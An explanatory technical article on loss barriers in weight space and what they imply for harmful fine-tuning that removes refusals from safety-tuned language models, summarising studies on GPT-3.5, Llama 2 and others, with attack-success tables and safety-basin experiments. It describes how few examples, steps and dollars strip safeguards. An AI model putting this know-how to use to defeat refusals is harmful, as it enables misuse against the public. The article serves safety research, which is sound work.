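# Loss barriers between safety-tuned and harmfully fine-tuned language models

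## What a loss barrier is and why it matters for refusals

A language model is a neural network that takes the start of a passage and computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. It writes by choosing one token after another. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Current models have billions of weights. A full set of weights is a point in weight space, which has one dimension per weight. Two versions of the same model are therefore two points, and researchers can build and test the models that lie between them.

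A loss barrier is a stretch of models with higher loss on the path between two trained models. Researchers first studied barriers between image classifiers. Barriers matter for safety because companies train language models to refuse dangerous requests, and a small amount of further training can remove the refusals. If a barrier lay between the refusing model and the compliant one, that training would have to pass through higher loss to cross it. Without a barrier, the shape of the loss doesn't protect the refusals, and a developer who publishes the weights has to find protection elsewhere or try to build it in.

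Loss measures how badly a model does on a given set of data, so lower is better. For language models, it is usually the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next in a text. A loss of 3.0 corresponds to a typical probability of about 5% for the right token, and a loss of 1.0 to about 37%. The same weights have a different loss on every set of data, so a model's loss is meaningful only when the data is specified.

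Training lowers the loss by gradient descent. A program works out how to change each weight to reduce the loss on a few examples, adjusts all the weights slightly in those directions, and repeats. Developers first pretrain a model on a very large body of text, then fine-tune it, which means they train it further on a smaller and more specific set. Safety tuning is fine-tuning that teaches refusals, either from written examples of good answers or by reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's judgements of answers steer the training. Harmful fine-tuning trains a safety-tuned model on examples in which the assistant complies with dangerous requests. Anyone can do this with an open-weight model, whose weights are public. With a closed model, the customer sends examples to the company's fine-tuning service, and the company runs the training.

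### Ten examples in 2023

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) showed how little harmful fine-tuning it takes to weaken a model's refusals. They trained two leading models of the day on 10, 50 or 100 harmful examples. They then tested the models on 330 instructions, 30 for each of 11 uses that OpenAI's and Meta's policies prohibited, and had GPT-4 score every answer from 1 to 5 for harm. Their harmfulness rate is the share of answers that scored 5. This is stricter than the attack success rate common in later work, which counts every harmful request the model answers.

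Fine-tuning on ten examples raised the harmfulness rate of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo from 1.8% to 88.8%, and a hundred examples raised it to 91.8%. Meta's open-weight Llama-2-7b-Chat went from 0.3% to 50.0% after ten examples and to 80.3% after fifty. None of the test instructions appeared in the training data, so the models had stopped refusing in general rather than just memorising ten bad answers. The GPT-3.5 run cost less than $0.20, and the ten-example run on Llama 2 took five gradient steps. Peter Henderson, a member of the team, stressed in a plain-language account for Stanford HAI, *Can Foundation Models Be Safe When Adversaries Can Customize Them?* (2023), that the open and closed models had lost their safeguards at similar cost and effort.

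Both models are now outdated, but the weakness persists. *RefusalGuard* (2026), which proposes a defence, uses fine-tuning on ten harmful examples as its stress test. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026) states that ten to a hundred examples can remove refusals, though it takes that figure from work published in 2023 and 2024. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026), another defence paper, provides newer measurements of the probability that a model opens its answer with a refusal. Across five models, that probability was between 0.52 and 0.92 before harmful fine-tuning and between 0.03 and 0.07 after it.

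Qi and colleagues concluded that safety tuning makes "relatively surface-level changes" to a model. That metaphor fits several shapes of the loss landscape. The refusing model might sit in a basin with a low barrier around it, near the edge of a basin with a high barrier, or on a slope with no barrier. We need a definition of a loss barrier to tell these apart.

### Three ways to measure a barrier

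The simplest route between two models is the straight line. Linear interpolation mixes the two sets of weights in proportions 1−λ and λ:

θ(λ) = (1−λ)·θ_safe + λ·θ_harmful

The interpolated model is the safe model at λ = 0 and the harmful one at λ = 1. If a weight is 0.20 in the safe model and 0.30 in the harmful one, it is 0.25 at the midpoint. Every λ in between gives a complete model that a researcher can run, even though no training produced it. *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2019) tested thirty evenly spaced values of λ between pairs of image classifiers.

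The mixtures may not work. Frankle and colleagues trained pairs of networks from the same random starting weights but fed them the data in different orders. In all but the smallest network, the error on the line between the trained pair rose to the level of random guessing. One source of such barriers is that a network's internal units have no fixed order. Shuffling them consistently moves the network to a different point in weight space without changing the function it computes, so averaging the original with the shuffled copy blends unrelated units. A safe model and its harmfully fine-tuned descendant are less prone to this mismatch because they share all their training up to the last stage.

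Mixtures of released language models can perform well. In *System 1&2 Synergy via Dynamic Model Interpolation*, Yang, Si and colleagues (2026) mixed two versions of one Qwen3 model, one built for quick replies and one for long reasoning, and found that accuracy on mathematics problems improved smoothly as λ rose from 0 to 0.9. Because the two versions' weights had a cosine similarity above 0.99 in every layer, they inferred that the versions share a basin. Such similarity makes a low barrier plausible but is not a measurement of the barrier.

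Three measures are in use, and they can disagree badly. Write L(λ) for the loss at point λ on the line.

The *mean-endpoint barrier* is the highest loss on the line minus the average of the two endpoint losses, max L(λ) − ½[L(0) + L(1)]. Frankle and colleagues applied this measure to error rates and treated anything under two percentage points as no barrier. They call two networks linearly mode connected if there is no barrier on the line between them.

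The *straight-line excess* is the largest amount by which the loss along the path exceeds a straight line between the two endpoint losses: max { L(λ) − [(1−λ)·L(0) + λ·L(1)] }. Entezari, Sedghi and colleagues (2021) introduced it in *The Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks* as a correction to the mean-endpoint barrier. Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025) use it in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* for transformers, the type of network behind today's language models.

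The *worse-endpoint excess* is the highest loss on the line minus the higher of the two endpoint losses: max L(λ) − max{L(0), L(1)}. It is positive only if the line passes through a model with higher loss than both endpoints. The idea goes back to work on level sets, the regions of weight space where the loss is at or below a given value. *Topology and Geometry of Half-Rectified Network Optimization* (Freeman and Bruna, 2016) analysed these sets mathematically. If both endpoints lie in one connected level set, there is a path between them along which the loss never exceeds that set's value.

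In an invented example, the loss on harmful answers is 3.0 at the safe model, which assigns them low probability, 2.2 halfway along the line to the harmful model, and 1.0 at the harmful model. The highest loss on the line is 3.0 and the endpoints average 2.0, so the mean-endpoint barrier is 1.0. A steady decline would give a loss of 2.0 at the midpoint, so the straight-line excess is 0.2. No point on the line has a higher loss than the safe model, so the worse-endpoint excess is 0.

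| Loss at the safe model, midway, at the harmful model | Mean-endpoint barrier | Straight-line excess | Worse-endpoint excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0, 2.0, 1.0 (steady fall) | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3.0, 2.2, 1.0 (the case above) | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 3.0, 3.4, 1.0 (a real hump) | 1.4 | 1.4 | 0.4 |

In the top row, the loss falls evenly from start to finish, yet the mean-endpoint barrier is 1.0. This measure can never be lower than half the gap between the endpoint losses, because the worse endpoint is itself a point on the line. That makes it unsuitable for studying refusals, since more thorough harmful fine-tuning widens the gap and raises the minimum barrier, whatever the losses in between.

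The flaw did no harm in the measure's original use, since Frankle and colleagues compared twin models trained on the same data, with nearly equal errors. Entezari and colleagues changed the formula because of the unequal case, arguing that a loss that changes linearly between the endpoints should count as no barrier. *BUMP* (Kiss, Muntag and colleagues, 2026) still defines the older measure only for models with approximately equal loss. *Layer-wise Linear Mode Connectivity* (Adilova, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2023) cautions that when two models perform very differently, the absence of a barrier does not mean that the models in between are any good, since a mixture whose loss lies exactly on the straight line between an excellent loss and a terrible one can be mediocre.

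The worse-endpoint excess is the better measure of whether the loss has to rise on the way from safe to harmful. In the example, the straight-line excess is 0.2 even though the loss falls at every step, because it falls slowly at first and faster later. A low worse-endpoint excess rules out a high barrier above the starting loss, but it can miss a rise that stays below it. Suppose the loss runs 3.0, 1.5, 2.5, 1.0. The excess is 0 because nothing exceeds the starting value, yet a training run that followed this line downhill would stop in the dip at 1.5 and face a climb of 1.0 to get out.

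### Which loss

The example used the loss on harmful answers. At least two other loss curves along the same line also matter, and a barrier can appear in one curve but not another.

The loss on general text measures whether the model still writes competent prose. Fine-tuning on a handful of examples need not change this loss much, so it should be roughly equal for the safe and harmful models, and all three measures then give about the same number. A barrier here would mean that mixtures of the two models are worse at modeling language than the models themselves.

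The other two losses use the same harmful prompts with opposite replies. *Booster* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) treats them as separate functions, one computed on safe answers and the other on harmful answers. Harmful fine-tuning raises the loss on refusals and lowers the loss on harmful answers, so both losses have very unequal endpoints. The mean-endpoint barrier is therefore large for both, even if neither curve has a hump.

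What a harmful fine-tuning run has to climb depends on what it minimises. In the notation of Qi and colleagues, the run looks for a change Δθ to the safe weights θ that minimises

Σ −log p(aᵢ | sᵢ, uᵢ; θ + Δθ)

where sᵢ is the system prompt of example i (the standing instructions to the model), uᵢ the user's message and aᵢ the harmful answer. The sum contains no term for refusals and none for general text. A steep rise in the loss on refusals therefore does nothing to slow the run, any more than a hill on somebody else's map. A hump in the loss on general text would not stop it directly either, though it could matter indirectly if broken models also predict harmful answers badly.

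The attack success rate is a fourth quantity. It is not a loss and can jump where the losses change smoothly, so a sudden jump in it is not evidence of a sudden jump in any loss. For example, if a model always picks its most probable token and the two leading openings are "I can't" and "Sure", a shift in the odds from 51–49 to 49–51 turns a refusal into compliance while the loss barely changes.

### What a falling training loss already settles

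A harmful fine-tuning run is itself a path through weight space from the safe model to the harmful one, with a point after every gradient step. If the loss on harmful answers falls steadily during the run, it never rises above its starting value, so the path's worse-endpoint excess is zero. Every successful run with a steadily falling loss therefore demonstrates, without any interpolation, that at least one path between the two models has no barrier in that loss.

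Huang and colleagues recorded such a run on a safety-tuned Llama2-7B. As the model trained on purely harmful data, its harmfulness rose and its loss on the training examples dropped sharply. Its loss on harmful answers not used in training also dropped, whereas a drop on the training examples alone could have been memorisation. For comparison, they trained the same model on SST2, a harmless dataset of film-review sentences labelled by sentiment. In that run, the loss on harmful answers rose slightly and the model's harmfulness hardly changed.

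The argument has a gap because gradient descent moves in discrete steps. The loss could fall with every step even if some steps jumped over a ridge of higher loss. In *A Walk with SGD*, Xing, Arpit and colleagues (2018) looked for such ridges in image classifiers by computing the loss at ten points between consecutive steps. They counted a barrier as crossed when the loss at any of these points was higher than at both ends. In their two larger networks, they found no crossings in 450 steps during the first pass through the data. During the hundredth pass, they found 13 in one network and 23 in the other, all low relative to the loss at that stage. More often the loss dipped between two steps, as if training were bouncing from one side of a valley to the other. They also found that the valley floor beneath the path was bumpy, so a run can avoid barriers at a higher loss that would obstruct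 it at a lower one. These were small vision networks, so the findings apply to language models only by analogy. In the ten-example run on Llama 2, there were only five intervals where a ridge could have been missed.

Two models can be connected by a curved path without a barrier even when the straight line between them has one. *Using Mode Connectivity for Loss Landscape Analysis* (2018) compared points from different stages of single training runs, again on image classifiers. In an ordinary run, the loss fell almost linearly along the straight segments between these points. In a run that periodically reset its step size to a large value, two of the segments passed through losses far above those at both ends, so training had gone either around a region of high loss or across it. A short fine-tuning run is more like the ordinary run, which is a reason to expect no barrier on the straight line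 between safe and harmful weights, but the loss along that line still needs to be measured.

Theory also suggests that curved paths can avoid loss barriers. Freeman and Bruna proved, for networks with a single hidden layer, that any two models with loss at or below some level can be joined by a continuous path whose loss stays below that level or a small tolerance, whichever is greater. The tolerance shrinks as the network gets larger relative to the difficulty of the task. They also constructed cases in which no such path exists, so whether models are connected depends on network size and data. Language models are far deeper than the networks in the theorem. Still, both the theory of large networks and the record of successful fine-tuning runs are evidence against a natural loss barrier that surrounds refusals on every side.

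The falling loss leaves open whether a barrier lies on the straight line between the two models' weights, whether the models along that line still write well, and whether a developer could train a model so that harmful fine-tuning meets a new barrier. The argument also does not cover fine-tuning runs that fail. A run can stall because it meets a barrier or because the slope is so gentle that each step barely lowers the loss, and the two causes call for different remedies.

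### Shallow and narrow basins

Papers on this subject often describe refusals as sitting in a basin, a region of weight space in which some chosen measure stays nearly constant and outside which it worsens fast. A basin is shallow if leaving it takes only a small rise in the measure, and narrow if leaving it takes only a small change in the weights. People use the two words interchangeably, but a basin can be shallow and wide, like a soup plate, or deep and narrow, like a test tube.

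Near the bottom of a smooth basin, the loss rises by roughly ½·c·d², where d is the distance from the minimum and c is the curvature, or how quickly the slope steepens. A rise of 0.5 takes a distance of 1 when c = 1 but only 0.1 when c = 100, so the second basin is ten times narrower at the same height.

The distinction between height and distance matters because a high barrier obstructs only training that minimizes that particular loss. The safe model is at a low point of the loss on refusals, but harmful fine-tuning minimizes the loss on harmful answers, which can still decrease from there. The depth of the refusal basin therefore doesn't hinder harmful fine-tuning. A wide basin slows it at least a little, because each step changes the weights by a limited amount and more steps are needed to leave.

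A result from Qi and colleagues fits this reading. When they mixed 100 examples of refusals into the 100 harmful ones, the harmfulness rate of the fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo fell from 91.8% to 23.0%, still well above the original 1.8%. The training run now minimised the loss on refusals too, which penalised leaving the basin. A company that runs a fine-tuning service can require such a mixture, but anyone who downloads open weights can leave the refusals out.

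Published definitions of the safety basin mostly concern its width. *AsFT* (2025) defines the basin by a ceiling on the attack success rate and a maximum distance in two random directions, and uses "narrow" to refer to distance. *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (2025) measures the basin's size by the amount of noise added to the weights. For Qwen2.5-7B, adding random noise with a standard deviation of 0.003 to every weight leaves the average safety score on a standard set of harmful requests at 0.9 or higher. The paper uses this figure to derive a lower bound on a fine-tuned model's safety, and the bound gets weaker the further fine-tuning has moved the weights.

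"Depth" has a less settled meaning. *Navigating the Safety Landscape* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduced the safety basin, the region where random changes to the weights leave refusals intact, and reports that basins differ in both depth and width. It defines depth as the margin between a model's attack success rate and the worst possible rate, averaged over nearby weights. This measures how safe the nearby models are, not their loss. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) uses "depth" to mean the number of tokens at the start of an answer over which safety tuning has changed the model's behaviour. A model can be shallow in this sense, with its refusals depending on the first few words, and still refuse after large random changes to its weights.

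## Classifiers fine-tuned from the same pretrained model

Much of the evidence on barriers between related models comes from classifiers, networks that sort an image or a sentence into one of a few categories. Researchers start from one set of weights, train it further in different ways, and test interpolations between the resulting models. This design resembles harmful fine-tuning, although the experiments don't involve safety. Researchers usually find no barrier, but the exceptions are more relevant to refusals because models on opposite sides of a barrier often solved the task in different ways.

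### Shared training and matched neurons

Frankle and colleagues found a high error barrier between their twin image classifiers when the two separated at the start of training. They also trained one network for a while before copying it, then trained both copies to the end on differently ordered data. The longer the network trained before it was copied, the lower the barrier between the copies. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, the barrier disappeared once the copies shared the first 1.5% of training for one network architecture and 3% for another. On the much larger ImageNet collection, the copies had to share 16% for one architecture and 20% for another.

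A late split also leaves the copies less time to drift apart, which could explain the result by itself. Frankle and colleagues therefore repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment with a full-length training run after every split. The barriers were the same, so the result came from the shared start rather than the shorter training after the split.

This suggests that there is no loss barrier on the line between a safety-tuned model and a harmful model fine-tuned from it. But Frankle's copies continued training on the same task and data, whereas harmful fine-tuning reverses part of what the safety-tuned model learned.

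When networks are trained from different random starting weights, researchers usually have to match their neurons before mixing them, by reordering one network's neurons until each lines up with its closest counterpart in the other. Reordering isn't enough for transformers. Their layers pass along a long list of numbers, which can be rotated, like the axes of a graph, without changing the network's output if the surrounding weights rotate with it. Theus and colleagues add this rotation to the matching. The excess loss along the straight line between two small GPT-2-style language models was 4.35 without matching, 1.58 with reordering alone and 0.41 with rotation as well.

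### Text classifiers in separate clusters

Earlier experiments found no loss barriers between image classifiers fine-tuned from the same pretrained model. Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, found barriers between some text classifiers. Every model in their main experiments started from BERT, a language model Google released in 2018, plus a new final layer that outputs a label. Models for the same task differed only in their random seed, which set the order of the training examples and, in two of the three tasks, the starting values of the new layer.

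In MNLI, the model judges whether one sentence follows from another. In QQP, it judges whether two Quora questions are duplicates, and in CoLA, whether a sentence is acceptable English. Each task has a diagnostic test that exposes shortcuts. The MNLI test pairs sentences such as "The judge thanked the lawyer" and "The lawyer thanked the judge", which share every word although neither follows from the other. A model that treats shared words as proof gets nearly all of these wrong. The QQP test similarly scrambles word order, and the CoLA test draws its sentences from linguistics papers that the training set did not use.

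Juneja and colleagues mixed every pair of models in steps of a tenth and computed the loss on 512 ordinary test examples. They then calculated the *convexity gap*, the largest straight-line excess between any two points on the line. This better measures humps that the excess over the whole line understates. For example, suppose four equally spaced points have losses of 3.0, 1.5, 2.5 and 1.0. The excess at the third point is about 0.83 over the whole line, but 1.25 over the stretch from the second point to the fourth, where a steady decline would have given a loss of 1.25 instead of 2.5.

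Grouping the models by convexity gap produced two clusters for each task, with low gaps within clusters and higher gaps between them. On MNLI, the smaller cluster held 12 of the 100 models. On CoLA, it held one of the 48 models, and every substantial gap involved that model. The paper plots the barriers' heights but does not list them. It reports that mixtures on a barrier also lost accuracy on ordinary examples.

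| Task and score | Models | Ordinary test: larger cluster, smaller cluster | Diagnostic test: larger cluster, smaller cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI (accuracy) | 100 | 84.4%, 83.9% | 30.1%, 9.6% |
| QQP (F1) | 100 | 0.879, 0.872 | 0.436, 0.424 |
| CoLA (Matthews correlation) | 48 | 0.601, 0.600 | 0.537, 0.576 |

A perfect score is 1 for both F1 and the Matthews correlation. The clearest example is MNLI, where the clusters differ by half a percentage point on ordinary examples but by about twenty on the diagnostic test. From this and other diagnostics, Juneja and colleagues concluded that the smaller cluster treats a sentence as an unordered bag of words, while the larger one uses some syntax. Even the larger cluster failed most of the diagnostic pairs, so it too relied on a shortcut, though a better one. On CoLA, the isolated model did best on the diagnostic test, so isolation isn't a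 sign of a worse model.

The QQP result is weaker because the clusters differ little on the diagnostic test, and a model's ordinary score predicted its position better than its diagnostic score did. Something other than word-order shortcuts may separate those clusters.

Several checks support the idea that the clusters are separate basins. Matching neurons between models changed nothing because they already lined up. Sharpness, a measure of how fast the loss rises around a model, predicted diagnostic scores much less well than cluster membership did. During training, QQP models near the boundary sometimes moved into the larger cluster, but those near a cluster's centre became more firmly settled in it, so longer training would not have moved them out of it.

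However, the barriers did not completely enclose the clusters. Juneja and colleagues easily found curved paths of nearly constant loss between an MNLI model from each cluster. Every model had also reached its cluster by gradient descent from BERT. The barriers therefore lay between models fine-tuned separately from the same starting point, whereas a harmful model is fine-tuned from the safety-tuned model itself.

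The clusters also depended on how the models were trained. RoBERTa has the same architecture as BERT but was pretrained for longer, and the models fine-tuned from it on MNLI had barriers of similar size but no clear clusters. Training BERT's new final layer alone before training the rest of the model greatly reduced the gaps. The untrained layer may be the cause, because its random values push the early updates in a different direction in each run. Harmful fine-tuning of a chat model adds no such layer, so it lacks this possible source of barriers.

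### Spurious cues and shared mechanisms

Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, tried to state the link between barriers and strategies precisely. They define a model's mechanisms by the features of the input that affect its performance. A model is *invariant* to a change, such as a new background behind an object, if the change leaves its average loss the same. Two models are *mechanistically similar* if they are invariant to exactly the same changes. With I(θ) for the set of changes to which the model with weights θ is invariant, the condition is

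I(θ₁) = I(θ₂)

Under this definition, two networks are similar if they have the same invariances, even if they compute their answers quite differently.

Lubana and colleagues created models with known mechanisms by adding a spurious cue to CIFAR-10 images, a box of three by three pixels whose position indicated the category. Networks learn such easy cues more readily than the shapes of animals and vehicles. The team could then remove the box, move it at random, or keep it and swap the picture behind it. A model that relies on the box fails when the box moves, and still predicts the category indicated by the box when the picture changes.

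Models trained with and without the box had a loss barrier on the straight line between them, even after neuron matching. A curved path avoided the barrier, as in Juneja's experiments.

Another experiment is closer to harmful fine-tuning because it compares a network with its own fine-tuned version. Lubana and colleagues trained a network on pictures with boxes, then fine-tuned it for 100 passes through pictures without them. With a small or medium step size, the fine-tuned network remained linearly connected to the original and still relied on the box when one was present. With a large step size, a barrier appeared and the network stopped relying on the box. A barrier appeared even with small steps if the box had perfectly predicted the label in the original training, because the original network had then learned nothing about the pictures themselves.

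In the large-step runs, fine-tuning easily reached the far side of the barrier because the barrier was in the loss on pictures with boxes, and the runs minimised only the loss on pictures without boxes. Similarly, harmful fine-tuning does not minimise the loss on refusals, so a barrier in that loss would not impede it.

Lubana and colleagues then used barriers as a tool. Their *connectivity-based fine-tuning* minimises the sum of three terms:

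- the ordinary loss on a small clean dataset without the cue
- a barrier term, which pushes the loss on data with the cue towards 1 at random points on the line back to the original model
- an invariance term, which pulls together the network's internal responses to pictures of the same category with and without the cue.

In one test, 60% of the CIFAR-10 training pictures contained the box, and 2,500 clean pictures were available for fine-tuning. Ordinary fine-tuning with medium-sized steps gave 75.7% accuracy on pictures without a box but only 23.6% on pictures with a randomly placed box. When the team swapped the picture but kept the box, the network chose the category indicated by the box 83.4% of the time. After connectivity-based fine-tuning, the three figures were 74.1%, 73.4% and 8.75%, the last close to the 10% expected from guessing. Dropping the barrier term reduced accuracy with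 a randomly placed box only from 73.4% to 69.3%. On the harder CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories, dropping it reduced the same accuracy from 36.4% to 17.5%. Creating a barrier therefore helped change what the network relied on, but it was only part of the method.

### Which way the implication runs

*Mechanistic Mode Connectivity* conjectures that two models with low loss on the same data must have different mechanisms if no matching of neurons removes the loss barrier between them. Equivalently, if the conjecture holds, two such models with the same mechanisms can always be linearly connected, after matching if necessary. The paper's experiments support the conjecture, but its abstract presents as demonstrated that a lack of linear connectivity implies different mechanisms.

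Models with different mechanisms do not necessarily have a barrier between them. In linear regression, for example, when several sets of weights fit the data perfectly, every mixture of two of them also fits perfectly, even if one set uses only the first input and the other only the second. Lubana and colleagues state that models with different mechanisms may be linearly connected.

They do prove a limited result in that direction for networks with one hidden layer that reach zero loss on an artificial dataset. The dataset contains several features, each sufficient to give the right answer. A feature's complexity is the number of straight pieces needed to draw the boundary between categories. If two such networks rely on features of different complexity, no reordering of neurons connects them linearly. The proof relies on the two networks' neurons being active for different inputs. It doesn't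 cover features of equal complexity, and language models are far from meeting its assumptions.

The absence of a barrier is therefore poor evidence that fine-tuning has preserved a mechanism. If the conjecture holds, though, a barrier that remains after matching is good evidence that a mechanism has changed.

### Pretrained language models

Other language models have not consistently shown barriers like Juneja's. In *Exploring Mode Connectivity for Pre-trained Language Models*, Qin, Qian and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned copies of T5, another Google model, on MNLI and on a reading-comprehension task. They varied the data order, the length of training and the random noise added to the starting weights. When they trained all the weights, the copies remained connected, with no significant loss of performance at 24 points along the line between them.

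One such result could be due to luck. Each comparison averaged three runs. If the models fine-tuned from T5 split into groups of 12% and 88%, as BERT's did, about 21% of random pairs would have one model from each group, and a set of three pairs would include no such pair almost half the time. But the line stayed flat in several different comparisons, so a difference between T5 and BERT is the more likely explanation.

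The amount of pretraining may affect whether fine-tuned models are connected. Qin and colleagues retrained RoBERTa from scratch and fine-tuned pairs of copies from successive checkpoints. For early checkpoints, accuracy dropped between the two copies' weights. This drop disappeared after 6,250 steps of pretraining, roughly 5% of the computation used to train BERT. Current chat models have had far more pretraining than that, which favours connectivity.

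Results differed for adapters, small modules that developers insert into a frozen model and train in its place. Performance dropped sharply along the straight path between two adapters trained from different random starting values, although a curved path avoided the drop. This is again a barrier between two models fine-tuned from the same pretrained model, and it doesn't imply a barrier between a model without an adapter and the same model with one.

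All these pairs had learned the same task. Rofin, Balagansky and Gavrilov (2022), in *Linear Interpolation In Parameter Space is Good Enough for Fine-Tuned Language Models*, instead compared models trained towards opposite behaviours, which is closer to comparing a model that refuses with one that complies. They fine-tuned one copy of GPT-2 Large, an OpenAI model from 2019, on positive film reviews and another on negative ones. Along the line from the negative model to the positive one, the generated text became steadily more positive. Its predictability, measured with a larger GPT-2 model, stayed about the same, so there was no barrier in that measure of quality. But mixtures of two small GPT-2-style models that shared an architecture and were pretrained separately failed at basic language modelling.

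Rofin and colleagues explain the smooth transition by the small distance that fine-tuning moves the weights. Over a short distance, a network's output scores s change almost in proportion to the weights:

s(θ₀ + Δ) ≈ s(θ₀) + J·Δ

where θ₀ is the parent, Δ the change in the weights and J the matrix of slopes at θ₀. The scores of a half-and-half mixture are then the average of the two models' scores. The usual loss is a convex function of the scores, which means that its value at an average of two sets of scores is never above the average of its two values. It follows that

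L(λ) ≤ (1−λ)·L(0) + λ·L(1)

so the straight-line excess is zero on any dataset, including refusals and harmful answers. The film-review models fit this account. Adding the difference between their weights to the original GPT-2 had almost the same effect as adding the difference between their output scores. The argument stops working once fine-tuning moves the weights far enough for the slopes to change, which may be what happened in Lubana's runs with large steps.

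### Work on transformers in 2025 and 2026

More recent work has mostly extended connectivity to models without a common parent. Theus and colleagues' matching method was the first to find low barriers between independently trained GPT-2-style models. *On Linear Mode Connectivity of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures* (2025) reports linear connectivity, after matching sub-networks, in networks that route each input to a few of many specialised sub-networks. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) applies matching to much larger published models. In *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers*, Yao, Zhang and Tian (2026) found curved low-loss paths without matching, both between independently trained image generators and between models that link images to text.

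*Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity* (2026) proves that two optimizers, the rules that turn gradients into weight updates, can lead to regions separated by a loss barrier. In its experiments on small GPT-2 models, matching left a noticeable barrier, and a path with one bend greatly reduced it. The older finding still holds for models with a common parent. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, ranks shared pretraining as the most important condition for connectivity.

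In 2026, Kiss and colleagues reported a "brief unexpected mid-interpolation peak", which is a rise in accuracy, not in loss. They matched 50 pairs of independently trained image classifiers, each 16 times the standard width, and mixed about 10% of one network into the other. Accuracy rose by 0.18 percentage points on average. Moving the same fraction of the way towards a random point gave no gain. The effect is small and nobody has shown it for a safety-tuned model and a harmfully fine-tuned version of it, but it suggests that a study of refusals should sample the line between two models near its ends as well as in the middle.

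### Two predictions for refusals

The classifier results suggest different outcomes depending on what harmful fine-tuning does to a model. If it keeps the parent's mechanisms for understanding requests and writing answers, and only stops refusals from being triggered, Lubana's conjecture predicts no loss barrier on the straight line between the two models when loss is measured on general text, where both do well. Runs of a few small steps should fit this case, since they barely move the weights.

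Harmful fine-tuning might instead give the model new mechanisms, for example after long training with large steps. A barrier would then be possible, but neither the conjecture nor the theorem for one-layer networks guarantees one. The conjecture also doesn't directly apply to the loss on refusals or on harmful answers, because the safe and harmful models are never both good at either.

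## Llama 2 fine-tuned on a hundred harmful examples

Testing either prediction requires a safety-tuned model, a harmful model fine-tuned from it, and the losses on the line between them. In the 2024 paper that introduced the safety basin, Peng and colleagues made such a pair from Llama-2-7B-Chat and explored the line. They plotted the attack success rate along it rather than a loss, so their experiment shows where refusals fail but not how high any loss barrier is.

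### Random changes to a refusing model

The paper's best-known result needs only one model. Peng and colleagues picked a random direction in weight space by drawing a number for every weight from a bell curve. They then rescaled the direction so that in each layer it was as long as the layer's own weights:

d̂ᵢ = (dᵢ / ‖dᵢ‖) · ‖θᵢ‖

Here θᵢ stands for the weights of layer i, dᵢ for the random numbers drawn for that layer, and ‖·‖ for length (the square root of the sum of the squares). Finally, they tested the models θ + α·d̂ for values of α between −0.5 and 0.5. At α = 0.1, every layer has moved by a tenth of its length. Without the rescaling, a distance that is trivial for a model with large weights could ruin one with small weights.

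They gave each perturbed model the first 80 requests from AdvBench, a standard set of 520 harmful instructions, and searched the answers for stock refusal phrases. They counted any answer without such a phrase as a successful attack. For surface plots, they added a second random direction. Two random directions in a space of seven billion dimensions are almost exactly perpendicular, with a typical cosine of about 0.00001.

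Peng and colleagues tested Llama-2-7B-Chat, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 and Vicuna-7B-v1.5, a chat model that outside developers built from Meta's pretrained Llama 2. In all four, small random changes to the weights did not change the attack success rate, but larger ones raised it abruptly. The flat region is called the safety basin. It was wider in the 13-billion-weight version of Llama 2 than in the 7-billion one. The basin also appeared when they used a separate model, Llama Guard 2, instead of the phrase search to judge the answers, and when they switched to another set of harmful requests.

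The flat floor surprised Peng and colleagues. Since ten examples can undo a model's refusals, they had thought the model might sit on a sharp point of the landscape, where any small change would make it less safe. By contrast, Llama 2's scores on three subjects from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models, changed gradually, and its algebra score was highest at α = 0.2 rather than at the original weights. Peng and colleagues concluded that the basin shape is unique to safety. *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* contradicts this, reporting basins outside which models lose all their capabilities.

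In sample answers from the edge of the basin along one random direction, Llama 2 solved a simple arithmetic problem at α = −0.25 but complied with a request about computer viruses. At α = 0.25 it still refused that request but failed the arithmetic problem, saying that the question lacked information. At −0.5 and 0.5 it answered both with gibberish. Refusals and competence can therefore fail separately, and the basin can extend further on one side than on the other.

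The phrase search counts gibberish as a successful attack because gibberish contains no refusal phrase. Llama 2 stayed fluent except where α was above about 0.4 or below about −0.4, the outer fifth of the range. High attack success in that outer fifth may therefore reflect gibberish rather than harmful answers.

### From the chat model to the harmful one

Peng and colleagues also interpolated between pairs of models, starting with the pretrained Llama 2, which has had no safety tuning, and the chat model. Attack success was much lower at the chat end, and it was flat around the chat model. With the chat model's prompt format, attack success on the pretrained model was below 100% because the model repeated the system prompt, whose wording triggered the phrase search, not because it refused anything.

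They made the model at the harmful end of the second line by fine-tuning the Llama 2 chat model on examples that Qi and colleagues had published, and they did the same with Vicuna. The table gives attack success rates on all 520 AdvBench requests.

| Fine-tuning data | Llama-2-7B-Chat | Vicuna-7B-v1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2% | 2.5% |
| 10 harmful examples | 85.2% | 89.2% |
| 50 harmful examples | 90.2% | 94.0% |
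| 100 harmful examples | 95.4% | 96.7% |
| 100 harmful and 100 safe examples | 0.2% | 1.2% |

The 0.2% in the last row is one request out of 520. On the 80 requests used for the landscape plots, both models reached 100% after training on a hundred harmful examples. With the safe examples added, they scored 0% and 1.3%.

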